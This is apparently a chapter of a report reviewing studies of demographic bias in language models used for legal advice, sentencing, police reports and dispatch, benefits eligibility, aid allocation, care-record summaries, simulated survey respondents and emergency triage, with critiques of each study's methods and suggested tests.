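No later event shows how long an offender should have spent in prison, whereas hospital records eventually show how ill a patient was. Court records show only what a judge decided, and the judge may have been biased. Testers of legal models therefore rely heavily on counterfactual tests and on lawyers who can say which facts may legally affect a decision.

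Language models tell people their rights, help courts and police draft and summarise documents, and predict or propose judgments. The first two uses are already real. Members of the public ask general chatbots legal questions, and *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean set of tests for court work, cites an OECD report that judges are beginning to use models to find information and analyse case law. Proposing judgments is still almost entirely experimental, though a Colombian judge came close to it by quoting ChatGPT in a ruling. The largest study of bias covers sentencing, the task furthest from real use.

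### Names in everyday advice

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about named people, but none of their prompts involved a legal question. They asked what to offer a seller for a bicycle, car or house, who would win a chess match or an election, how early a team would draft an athlete, and what salary to offer a new employee. They wrote 42 prompts, covering 14 situations at three levels of detail. They ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names and collected 168,000 answers.

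Answers were generally most favourable for white men's names and least favourable for Black women's names. Including a relevant number, such as the car's estimated value, removed the gap in most situations. Descriptive details had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened it. This could matter in law because people often ask what to claim or accept in a settlement before they have a relevant figure. A tester could ask such a question with and without the amount of a comparable award.

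Salinas and colleagues also explain that under American law, a name test may reveal disparate impact, the kind of discrimination in the 1971 case about high school diplomas. Someone still has to examine whether the disparity is justified. The test does not directly show disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, since only the name changes.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The main model tested was a 2023 preview version of GPT-4, and even then two other studies had found models favouring minorities. Nobody appears to have repeated the 42 prompts on current models. The closest recent test, Vohra and Ravikiran's study of hiring, lending and triage, found no significant effect of names. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* did find a preference for white names in 300,000 answers from six models, but race had a smaller effect than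 gender, age or the name's popularity. Those models were also filling gaps in sentences, which is a very different task from advising a tenant.

### Parenting time in a Czech divorce

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, tested a question that a parent might ask. They described a divorcing couple with two children, told four models to apply Czech law, and asked how much time the children should spend with each parent. One version called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. A final paragraph gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heroin use, violence or moving the children to Prague without the other's consent. They ran each combination 20 times.

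In both versions the second parent had taken parental leave and earned slightly less, which was also a clue to the parents' sex. The effect of the names is therefore the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent2 and Parent1. The table gives these gaps in percentage points of parenting time, averaged over the nine problems.

| Model | Eve's share minus Adam's | Parent2's share minus Parent1's | Effect of the names |
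|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Llama 3.3 slightly favoured the second parent whatever the names, so it may have been responding to the parental leave or the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the largest gap, but some of its figures look odd. It gave a violent Adam 27% of the time with the children and a violent Parent2 30%, but a violent Eve 68%. That is close to the 70% left for the other parent when Parent2 was violent, so the script may have recorded the wrong parent's share in some runs. This is only a guess, and the researchers generally did not keep the full answers needed to check it.

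Harašta and colleagues rightly call their results preliminary. The study covered only one family and four mostly small models, without significance tests, and 13% of the answers were unusable. Adam was also always named first, while Eve was always the one who took leave. A fuller test would swap the order of the names and who takes leave, and would use several families.

Even a reliable gap would need interpretation. Czech law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but in 2024 courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model could reasonably mention this pattern when asked what a court will probably do, but should not assume it when asked how parents should divide time with their child. If it does assume the pattern, a father may settle for less time than a court would have given him. Testers should ask the two questions separately.

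### Reading and summarising court documents

*TriBench-Ko* covers four tasks that a court might give a model: summarising rulings, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and analysing evidence. In each task, the model reads a document and judges whether a statement about it is correct. To test for demographic bias, the researchers changed a party's sex, nationality or social position where that detail had no legal relevance. A model passed only if it answered correctly for both versions.

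This scoring mixes bias with ordinary error, because a model that gets both versions wrong also fails, even though it treated the two parties alike. The published averages allow a rough separation. GPT-5.4 got both versions right in 80.8% of pairs, and 85.2% of its individual answers were right. Each pair contains two answers, so

share of pairs with exactly one right answer = 2 × (85.2% − 80.8%) = 8.8%

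GPT-5.4's answer changed in about 9% of pairs and was wrong both times in about 10%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were about 6% and 20%. Random variation probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's changes, since its answers to identical prompts agreed 99.5% of the time.

But bias may not explain all the changes. In a published example, the original statement refers to "the plaintiff" and the altered one to a female plaintiff, so the model could be responding to the extra wording. The scores also don't show which group did better. The demographic tests came from only 28 source items, so the result is best treated as a reason to run a larger test.

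The models judged statements that people had prepared and wrote no summaries themselves, so the test cannot show whether a model's own summary would stereotype a woman or a foreigner. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) mention a 2023 study by Deroy and Maity that did look for bias in summaries of judgments, but they criticise it for lacking the statistical tools to support firm conclusions.

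Omissions may be the more serious risk. The 13 models tested in *TriBench-Ko* did worst at detecting important omissions, with an average score of 0.45 out of 1. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, accepted a summary that correctly reported a contract as void but left out the evidence about the plaintiff's mental capacity. If models leave out one group's evidence more often, their summaries could lead to unequal decisions, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether they do.

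### Police reports

Published work on policing consists largely of warnings. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists an American product, Truleo, which is advertised as producing timelines, summaries and suggested next steps from a department's case files. If officers describe similar incidents differently depending on a suspect's race, a model may classify and summarise them differently too. It may also turn a mildly hostile description into a plainly hostile one.

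*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) adds that a model drafting a witness statement might guess a person's sex from their job or repeat language that blames victims. When a tool drafts from audio, mistakes in the transcript can also carry over into the report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), by Ibrahim, Fu and colleagues, some of them engineers at Axon, addresses drafting from imperfect transcripts. The draft will misquote speakers of a dialect more often if the software mishears them more often.

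No published study seems to have measured racial bias in police reports drafted by a language model. A trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary in England may already have produced the material for one, because officers using a drafting tool had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement. A tester could use these records to see whether a word like "aggressive" came from the recording, the software or the officer, and whether officers remove such words equally often for suspects of different races. The tester could also give the software the same transcript twice, changing only the suspect's name.

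### Sentencing in *LLMs on Trial*

Hu and colleagues tested language models as judges. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and defined 65 labels that should not affect the sentence, with 161 values in total. They put each value into each judgment, which produced 177,100 versions. Some labels described the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, religion or savings. Others described the judge, the prosecutor, the defence lawyer or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online.

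The researchers told each model that it was a judge proficient in Chinese law and asked for a sentence in months. They tested 16 models, most of them small or mid-sized, released between January 2024 and January 2025. The main results cover 15 of them at temperature zero.

The researchers needed legal knowledge to decide which facts were irrelevant. Bribery and some other offences depend on the defendant holding public office, so changing the defendant from an official to a farmer would make no legal sense. The researchers excluded these offences from the tests of occupation and education. They also excluded defendants under 18 or over 75 from the tests of age, because Chinese law treats them differently. Testers in other countries need local lawyers to draw up exclusions for each offence.

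The altered cases are still somewhat artificial. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Defendant is female", which could contradict the rest of the judgment, and then instructed the model to treat it as true. Some insertions, such as the judge's savings, would rarely appear in a real case file. A model's output might reflect the contradiction or the oddity as well as the fact itself.

### Three measures of unfair sentencing

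The first measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when a label changes, averaged over all the labels. It also counts changes caused by random variation. At temperature zero, inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 59%, with a median of 17%. At temperature 1, Qwen2.5-72B's inconsistency rose from 14% to 60% on the same cases and labels, so most of that 60% must be random variation.

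To measure bias, Hu and colleagues checked whether sentences moved in one direction. For each label they fitted an equation of this form:

log(sentence in months + 1) = baseline for the case + α × changed fact

"Changed fact" is, for example, 1 if the defendant is female and 0 if the defendant is male. Each case has its own baseline, so the equation compares a robbery only with other versions of the same robbery. The logarithm turns differences in months into proportions, which keeps the longest sentences from dominating the result. If α is 0.05, the changed fact lengthens the sentence by about 5%, or three months on a five-year term.

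The remaining measure, which the paper calls imbalanced inaccuracy, tests whether a model's predicted sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. Suppose a man and a woman were both sentenced to 150 months, and the model predicts 100 months for the man and 200 for the woman. The model is biased but equally accurate for both, since each prediction is off by 50 months. If it had predicted 150 months for the man and 200 for the woman, it would have been both biased and less accurate for the woman.

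In practice, this measure partly repeats the measure of bias. The average error was more than twice the length of the real sentence, which can only happen if the models' sentences are often far too long. Anything that shortens an overlong sentence also makes it more accurate. GLM-4, for instance, gave defendants without savings sentences about 5% shorter than those it gave defendants with a million yuan, and its average error was about three months smaller for the defendants without savings.

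### How large the effects were

The table counts the models with a significant effect in the paper's detailed results, which do not cover every model in full.

| Change in the case | Models with longer sentences | Models with shorter sentences | Range of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female defendant instead of male | 6 | 3 | −4% to +11% |
| Ethnic minority defendant instead of Han Chinese | 2 | 6 | −13% to +4% |
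| Defendant without savings instead of with a million yuan | 1 | 8 | −12% to +8% |
| Detention or other restrictions before trial | 8 | 1 | −4% to +10% |
| High court instead of primary court | 11 | 0 | +2% to +10% |

Most effects in the full results are a few per cent, smaller than these extremes. The most consistent effect comes from the court's level, which is not a demographic factor. More serious cases usually go to higher courts, so the models may have learned to associate higher courts with more serious crimes. The effects of sex and ethnicity differ in direction between models.

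These effects are also small compared with the models' ordinary errors. The predicted sentences differed from the actual ones by 65 months on average. The models would be too inaccurate to serve as judges even if they treated every group alike.

Each label has one reference value, which leaves 96 comparisons for each model. At the paper's threshold of p < 0.1, about ten of these would look significant if no label had any effect. The 15 models had between 12 and 39 significant results, and Hu and colleagues calculated that chance was very unlikely to explain the results for 14 of them. Their calculation treats the comparisons as independent. They are not entirely independent, because the versions with Muslim, Buddhist and Christian defendants are all compared with the same atheist version, but this can hardly explain counts as high as 39.

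The count shows that a model responds to some irrelevant facts, but not which ones. To identify them, the tester has to correct the individual results for multiple comparisons. GLM-4's sentences for women were about 3% shorter (p = 0.012), a difference that would not be significant after Holm's correction for 96 comparisons. Gemini Flash 1.5's were 11% longer (p < 0.0005), which would still be significant. Anyone citing the study as evidence of bias against a particular group should name the model and rely on results that remain significant after correction.

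### Why agreement with past judges is a poor goal

Choosing the model whose prison sentences best match real ones can favour a model that copies judges' bias. Suppose judges have given migrants 63 months and local people 60 months for the same crimes. A model that gives everyone 60 months matches the sentences for local people but is three months too low for migrants. Measured by imbalanced inaccuracy, it would look unfair to migrants, while a model that copied the judges' disparity would look perfect. The care-management algorithm went wrong in a similar way.

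Hu and colleagues report that the more accurate models in their study had a larger number of significant biases, and suggest that models pick up disparities as they learn from real judgments. Another plausible explanation is that random variation in a model's answers makes the model less accurate and its biases harder to detect. LFM 40B had the largest errors, the most inconsistency and the fewest significant biases.

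The paper's detailed results give little support to its further claim that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. One of its examples is leniency towards women, but six of the nine models with a significant effect gave women longer sentences. Another is harsher treatment of defendants with rural household registration, but the test compared local registration with registration in another province. It found four significant effects of about 1% or 2%, two in each direction.

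Researchers can still use past sentences to check whether the sentences a model recommends roughly match the seriousness of the crime. To judge fairness, it would be better to have several experienced lawyers agree on a reasonable range of sentences for each test case, without being told the defendant's group or the original sentence.

### Bail and asylum

There seems to be no published test of language models for bias in bail decisions or asylum claims. The long debate over COMPAS concerned a conventional risk score, not a language model. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) examines whether models decide immigration cases consistently and as people do. A model could do both and still judge claims from one group of asylum seekers to be false more often, especially if the people whose decisions it matches do the same.

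The measurements closest to legal advice and court decisions come from police dispatch. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,800 answers from 11 models on 15 pairs of emergency calls in English and Mandarin. Bias appeared when the seriousness of the incident was unclear and largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by gender and race. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin, and racial bias was stronger in English.

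If the same holds elsewhere, bail and asylum cases are a particular concern, because many depend on whether an official believes an uncertain account. As in triage, tests in both areas should include many doubtful cases in every language the office uses.

Testing legal advice also requires unusual care about which facts are legally relevant. An asylum claim may rest on the applicant's nationality or religion, so changing either can change the right answer. A tester could instead keep the facts of the persecution the same and vary the applicant's schooling, fluency or way of telling the story. In a bail case, a homeless defendant may be harder to contact about a court date, and a judge could legitimately consider that. But homelessness alone does not make the defendant dangerous, so the tester should ask the model about the risk of absence and the risk of violence separately.

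## Testing public services and policy work

Answers about benefits are easier to grade than answers about prison sentences, because a scheme's rules usually determine who qualifies. Much other public work is harder to grade because reasonable officials can disagree about the right answer. For example, an agency may want a model to rank urgent calls, divide limited money, summarise case files or predict public opinion.

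### Eligibility questions

Kearney and colleagues placed real conversations before the questions they asked Llama3 and Qwen3. For each of 50 US government benefits, they wrote one question describing a person who qualified and another describing a person who did not. They also asked about health, law, politically contested facts and starting salaries.

The researchers used two measures. Sensitivity is the share of questions in a field on which a model's answers differed significantly between one group and a reference group, such as women and men. Bias is the average difference across all the questions in a field. For benefits, it comes from an equation of this form:

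log-odds of "eligible" = baseline for the question + β × woman + controls

A negative β means the model is less likely to tell women than men that they qualify. A model that favoured women on half the questions and men on the other half could have a sensitivity of 100% and a bias of zero.

In some fields, the models changed their answers for women or for Black users on more than half of the questions. The average differences were much smaller.

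| Field | Main average differences |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men |
| Law | Llama3 gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than men; Qwen3 gave Black users more favourable answers than White users |
| Medicine | Both models tended to advise non-White users to seek care more often; Qwen3 advised non-binary people to do so less often than men |
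| Politics | Both models gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users, and more conservative ones to Black users |
| Pay | Both models suggested lower salaries for non-White users, with a largest gap of just over $400 |

The benefits result avoids one weakness of the medical and legal results, because the researchers did not choose benefits questions that the model was unsure about. However, they measured whether answers differed, not whether they were correct. Half of the benefits questions described someone who did not qualify, so a model could call fewer women than men eligible because it correctly rejected more of the women who did not qualify. Since the correct answers were known, a tester could compare how often each model wrongly rejected eligible men and eligible women.

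A larger problem is that the conversations differ in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. The researchers adjusted for whether a conversation was unguided, about values or about something controversial, but two controversial conversations can still cover very different subjects. The great majority of the Black participants were from Africa, and the analysis of ethnicity did not adjust for region. A gap between Black and White users may therefore reflect where they live and what they discuss. It is weak evidence of how a model would treat Black Americans, who are more likely than Black people elsewhere to ask about American benefits.

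Without correction for the large number of significance tests, about 5% of questions would look sensitive by chance. That cannot explain figures above 50%, but it could explain a quarter to a half of the 10% to 20% reported for non-binary people. The questions also share conversations, so one accidental difference between two groups' conversations could affect many questions at once. A tester could check for this by repeatedly shuffling the group labels among the users, rerunning the analysis each time and counting how many questions look sensitive by chance.

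A benefits agency could get firmer evidence by asking people from different groups to put the same question in their own words, which would vary the wording while keeping the facts and subject the same.

### Urgency of police calls

American call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, and a shortage of dispatchers may lead them to use it more widely. In the police dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues had 11 models read call transcripts and choose one of five priority levels, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). They measured bias as the average level with a demographic cue minus the average level without it. For gender, they subtracted the level for a man from the level for a woman.

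Six of the 15 calls described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. The average absolute difference was 0.015 levels in these calls and 0.207 in the other nine, where the transcript left the danger unclear. Of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, 34 showed a difference of at least half a level, and all 34 involved unclear calls.

| Call | Change in the transcript | English | Mandarin |
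|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim dress or name added | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| A man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim dress or name added | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| A man follows the caller home at night | "Black man" added | −0.22 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| A drunk man harasses people outside a bar | "Black man" added | +0.12 | +0.06 (not significant) |
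| A stranger follows the caller home at night | Female caller instead of male | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The models gave the call about the man with a backpack near the monument a lower priority when he was Muslim, whereas a simple stereotype of Muslims as dangerous would raise the priority of both backpack calls. A few models accounted for most of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the call's priority by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. The models also gave a lower priority to a caller followed by a Black man than to one who did not describe the man's race. Guey and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for racial bias. If so, the overcorrection makes callers wait longer for help.

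These shifts don't show which priority was right, because the researchers did not set a correct one for each call. The race test also lacks a version with "a White man", so the models could be reacting to any description of a suspect.

The 19,800 answers are weaker evidence than 19,800 independent answers would be, because the models ran at temperature zero and the 30 runs of each transcript differed only in phrases such as "Hi, can you hear me?" The ranking of religion above gender and race therefore depends on five calls for each. Averages that ignore the direction of a change are also less reliable, since random variation can only raise them and answers to unclear calls probably vary more. Changes that went the same way in most models are better evidence. For example, nine of the 11 models raised the priority of the abandoned bag call in English.

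A police force choosing a model should test it on calls drawn from the force's own hardest cases, such as loitering, suspicious parcels and arguments next door. The choice of model also matters a lot, since the average difference was 0.269 levels for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick.

### Sharing out aid

*FairFund-Bench* tests whether models' bias changes when they compare applicants, as an official with a fixed budget must, instead of rating one case at a time, as a dispatcher does. Lukk wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding appeals, and combined them with names to make 600 versions. Fourteen models rated requests from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among the applicants.

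When models rated requests one at a time, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When models ranked requests against each other, Asian applicants came 0.067 places lower than White applicants. Hispanic applicants came 0.044 places lower, though the interval for that estimate just included zero, and Black applicants ranked about the same as White applicants. This contrast between rating and ranking is real in these data but tiny, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not find it in hiring, lending or triage.

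When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount. When the requests also described different situations, equal splits almost disappeared, and the average gap between White applicants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of the $2,500 each of the four applicants would get in an equal split. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. That may be right, but these averages ignore direction, so a model that weighs different situations will show some gap by chance, while one that always splits the money equally will show none.

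The stated cause of the hardship had a far larger effect than the name.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Outside cause, such as a layoff, instead of the applicant's own choice | +$469 |
| Applicant's own choice instead of a stigmatised cause, such as drinking | +$691 |
| Stigmatised cause with signs of recovery instead of without | +$795 |

Surveys in Western countries find that people judge welfare claimants in much the same way, and Lukk deliberately leaves open whether models should copy them. A model used by a public agency should follow the scheme's rules. An unemployment scheme may have a rule about people who resign, but if a rent scheme considers only income and arrears, a model that gives less to someone who lost a job through drinking is adding a rule the scheme doesn't have. A test that varies only claimants' names would miss this, but the agency can check for it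 by keeping the income and arrears the same and changing only the reason for them.

### Summaries of care records

In England, social workers write descriptions of older people's needs, and care managers use such records to decide how much help each person gets and how soon. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 of these descriptions from a London council and swapped the person's gender in a copy of each. He left out records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Two open models from 2024, Gemma and Llama 3, and two older ones, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at six lengths.

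The table compares how often the summaries of the male and female versions used words about health. The last column counts the individual words that a model used significantly more for one gender.

| Model | Physical health words, men compared with women | Mental health words, men compared with women | Words used unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | +4.7% | +8.1% | 34 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | −0.6% | −0.6% | 0 |
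| BART | 0% | +6.0% | 21 |
| T5 | +1.3% | −3.3% | 2 |

Only Gemma showed statistically significant gender differences in its use of health words. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. For the same hospital admission, it wrote that a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" but that a woman had "subsequent health complications". It also more often described women as coping "despite" their impairments.

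These were mostly omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a term that was not in the record. A care manager would therefore find nothing false in the woman's summary, but might still give her case a lower priority.

Counting words worked better than scoring tone. Rickman tried three tools for scoring tone. He dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records. The other two both rated Gemma's summaries as more negative for men, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so they are unlikely to have been measuring the same thing. A more negative summary may also help the person it describes, if it lists more needs.

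The study did not test whether anyone received less care. It used short records from one council, and both of the newer models are now over two years old. The tests of health words treated each word as independent evidence, but the six summaries of a record repeat much of the same material. That makes Gemma's differences look more certain than they are, though the paired examples show the same pattern.

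In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) found much less bias when models summarised requests than when they decided them. Working with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o either decide or summarise 70 short requests, such as applications for a loan, a visa or welfare. They tested the requests in English and Dutch and varied the applicant's age, gender and background.

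The decisions were biased, mostly in favour of women, younger people and African Americans. When GPT-4o decided requests in Dutch that stated the applicant's background, African Americans had a 3.7-point higher chance of a "yes" than European Americans. In the ten requests where the model's answer was not already almost certain, the gap was 19.5 points.

To test the summaries, Huijzer and Chen removed all words that revealed the person's group and asked the model to decide again from the summary alone. Of 64 comparisons with the reference groups, one was significant, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. The summaries' length, tone and similarity to the original also hardly differed between groups.

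The two studies are compatible. They tested different models, and Llama 3 also treated men and women alike in the London records. The Dutch requests averaged only 120 words and balanced points for and against, which left little for a model to omit. A yes-or-no decision also doesn't capture differences in detail. "Health complications" and "delirium" might both lead to a "yes", but a care manager deciding on hours of help needs to know which it was.

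A council could combine the two methods. Its staff would list the facts in each record that affect a person's needs, such as falls, confusion or living alone, and count how many appear in the summaries of the male and female versions. Staff who don't know which version each summary came from could then propose a number of care hours based on it.

### Simulated respondents

Surveys and consultations are slow, so officials may be tempted to ask a model to answer as, for instance, a Black woman or a pensioner. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether such prompts bring a model's judgments closer to those of the group. They used 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who scored short texts on five-point scales for how offensive, polite or intimate they were. Twenty-three open models rated the same texts, with and without a description of the human rater.

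For each text, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five answers with the answers that members of the group gave:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move to match) / 4

If a model rates everything one step too high, its similarity is 0.75. Comparing whole distributions matters because averages can hide disagreement. In one example, men and women gave a comment the same average rating for offensiveness, but the men chose the middle of the scale, while some women chose one end and some chose the other.

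Without any description, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a description improved the match for every group in models that had only been pretrained. In instruction-trained models, the kind officials would use, it slightly improved the match for White people and men but worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The decline was largest for offensiveness, where similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the ratings one step further from those of real Black raters. For Black women, similarity fell by 0.087.

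The next table shows the reason. It gives average ratings of offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | How far the group's ratings were from everyone's average | How far the description moved the instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Black raters found the texts more offensive than the average rater did, but the models exaggerated the difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the models' ratings shifted as if women were more easily offended. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the description calls up a stereotype of the group.

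The results don't divide as neatly between majority and minority groups as their summary suggests. Similarity also fell for people with graduate degrees, while it rose for those with only a high school education. On politeness, it didn't fall for any minority group, mainly because the models had initially rated the emails as too impolite and almost any description raised their ratings. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's distribution often comes from a handful of people. Rating an email is also very different from having a view on housing policy.

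In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed US federal regulations and asked models how the proposals should change. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched something a real person or organisation had submitted. The models' points were broad, with few of the citations and personal experiences found in real comments. Most models' feedback overlapped most with comments from government bodies, covering up to 68% of their claims, and least with comments from labour unions, covering as little as 26%. Asking models to adopt a persona did not remove this skew.

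A low match may arise because unions raise specific workplace problems that a general answer would miss, so it does not by itself show hostility to unions. Either way, an official who consulted the model instead of the public would hear less of what unions had to say and more of what government already thought. Officials could still use simulated respondents to find confusing questions before a real survey. They should not report the answers as the views of a group, and adding a demographic description does not replace asking the group's members.

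### Automatic coding of public comments

There can also be too many real comments to read. According to Spangher and colleagues, at least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse them. A model may label each comment as for or against a proposal, sort comments by theme and summarise the result.

A model's accuracy in identifying support or opposition is weak evidence of how well it identifies themes. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about what shops must stock to accept federal food assistance. All four correctly identified support or opposition in about 93% to 96% of the 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. But Mistral Medium sorted the full set into an average of 137 themes and GPT-5.4 into 237. On average, two models shared only 3% of their theme labels, compared with 13% for the same model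 under two differently worded prompts. Some of that disagreement is only in wording, because the measure counts "food access" and "access to food" as different themes.

A fixed list of themes makes the results look more consistent, but Najera and colleagues argue that it hides the disagreement without resolving it. For example, a comment from a shopkeeper who supports healthier food but cannot afford a larger fridge may be sorted under only "economic impact" or only "nutrition", which leaves out half of the shopkeeper's argument.

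Unusual views are especially easy to lose in a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a 2025 study of models summarising 1,000 opinions at a time, found that every model represented minority opinions less well than others. Participants were asked whether their own view was a minority one, so the result concerns rare opinions, not ethnic minorities. A summary has to leave something out, but American courts expect agencies to respond to significant comments, and a point that only one person makes can be significant.

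None of these studies tested whether models label comments differently depending on who wrote them. They might, because Törnberg found that models labelling texts rated writers of African American English as less educated. A model asked to pick out "substantive" or "expert" comments could therefore discard these writers' comments more often. To test this, an agency can rewrite a sample of comments in both African American English and informal mainstream English, keeping the arguments the same, and compare the labels. It should also sample real comments from each kind of contributor, including people who wrote only a few lines, and check how many of their arguments reach the final summary.

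## Reducing bias and checking that it worked

An organisation's options for reducing a model's bias depend on its access to the model. Anyone who writes the prompt can remove details from a case, add an instruction or ask the model to reason first. Training a model further usually requires access to its weights, and editing its internal representations always does. Any of these remedies can leave the bias in place or make the answers worse.

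EQUITRIAGE (Young and Matthews, May 2026), a gender audit of emergency triage, compared remedies that change only the prompt. The audit used 9,346 pairs of cases built from a Boston hospital's records. The two cases in each pair had the same age, complaint, vital signs and medicines, but one patient had a woman's name and sex and the other a man's. Five models gave each case an ESI level under four prompts, producing 374,275 ratings. The prompts were an ordinary one, one with a fairness instruction, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and the ordinary one without the patient's name, age and sex.

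### Bias under the ordinary prompt

In the next table, the ratio is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which the man did. The net figure follows from the first two columns:

net disadvantage to women = flip rate × (ratio − 1) / (ratio + 1)

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio | Net disadvantage to women | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
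| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

DeepSeek and Gemini clearly rated women as less urgent. Nemotron leaned slightly against men, and the other two models didn't clearly favor either sex. Nemotron changed its ratings by far the most often, but DeepSeek put women at the greatest disadvantage. DeepSeek's bias was worst for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

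A hospital that checked only calibration would have approved DeepSeek, the model with the strongest bias against women. Among the patients DeepSeek put at level 2, the hospital had admitted 58% of the women and 57% of the men, and the gap was no more than 1.3 percentage points at any level. The check would have missed the bias because a net shift of about four patients in a hundred barely changes the admission rate within a level.

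### Removing details from the input

The most obvious remedy is to remove details that could bias the model's answer. When Young and Matthews removed name, age and sex, Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the 0.4% they found when they ran identical prompts twice.

But with those details gone, the two cases in each pair are identical, so any remaining flips must be random. DeepSeek still gave different ratings to 11.9% of these pairs. Most of its original 12.0% was therefore probably noise too, and the evidence of bias is the direction of the changes. The same is true of Mistral. Young and Matthews measured rerun noise only for Gemini but treated anything above 5% as a sign of gender sensitivity in all five models. The flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% therefore overstate how often a patient's sex changed the rating.

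Removing all three details lowered DeepSeek's ratio from 2.15 to 1.00. When the researchers restored age but still hid name and sex, the ratio was 1.25, and they concluded that age accounted for part of the bias. But the two figures come from different comparisons. The 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, so it had to be close to one. The 1.25 comes from comparing the answer without name and sex to the model's original answer, given with both visible, so it may still include some of the original bias. Age cannot explain different treatment of a man and a woman who are the same age. It could act as a proxy for sex across a whole department if the women who come in are older than the men, but the researchers did not test this.

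Removal can also reduce accuracy. The next table shows how well the models agreed with the hospital's triage nurses. It uses a version of kappa (the chance-corrected measure described earlier) that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Name, age and sex removed | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
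| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

Removing age probably caused some of the loss in the third column, since chest pain means something different at 75 than at 25. The nurses may have been biased themselves, so a small drop in agreement with them is not necessarily a loss of quality, but Nemotron's fall from 0.44 to 0.21 is too large to dismiss. A hospital trying this remedy should normally keep age in, and keep sex wherever it affects the diagnosis.

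Other details can still reveal a patient's group. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Ethan Zhang added favourable and unfavourable versions of 32 details, such as insurance and missed appointments, to 220 emergency visits. For three-quarters of the details, GPT-4o-mini's average rating differed significantly between the two versions. Zhang also found that White patients were more likely than equally ill Black patients to arrive by ambulance. If a model treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of danger, it will tend to rate White patients as more urgent even when it isn't given their race.

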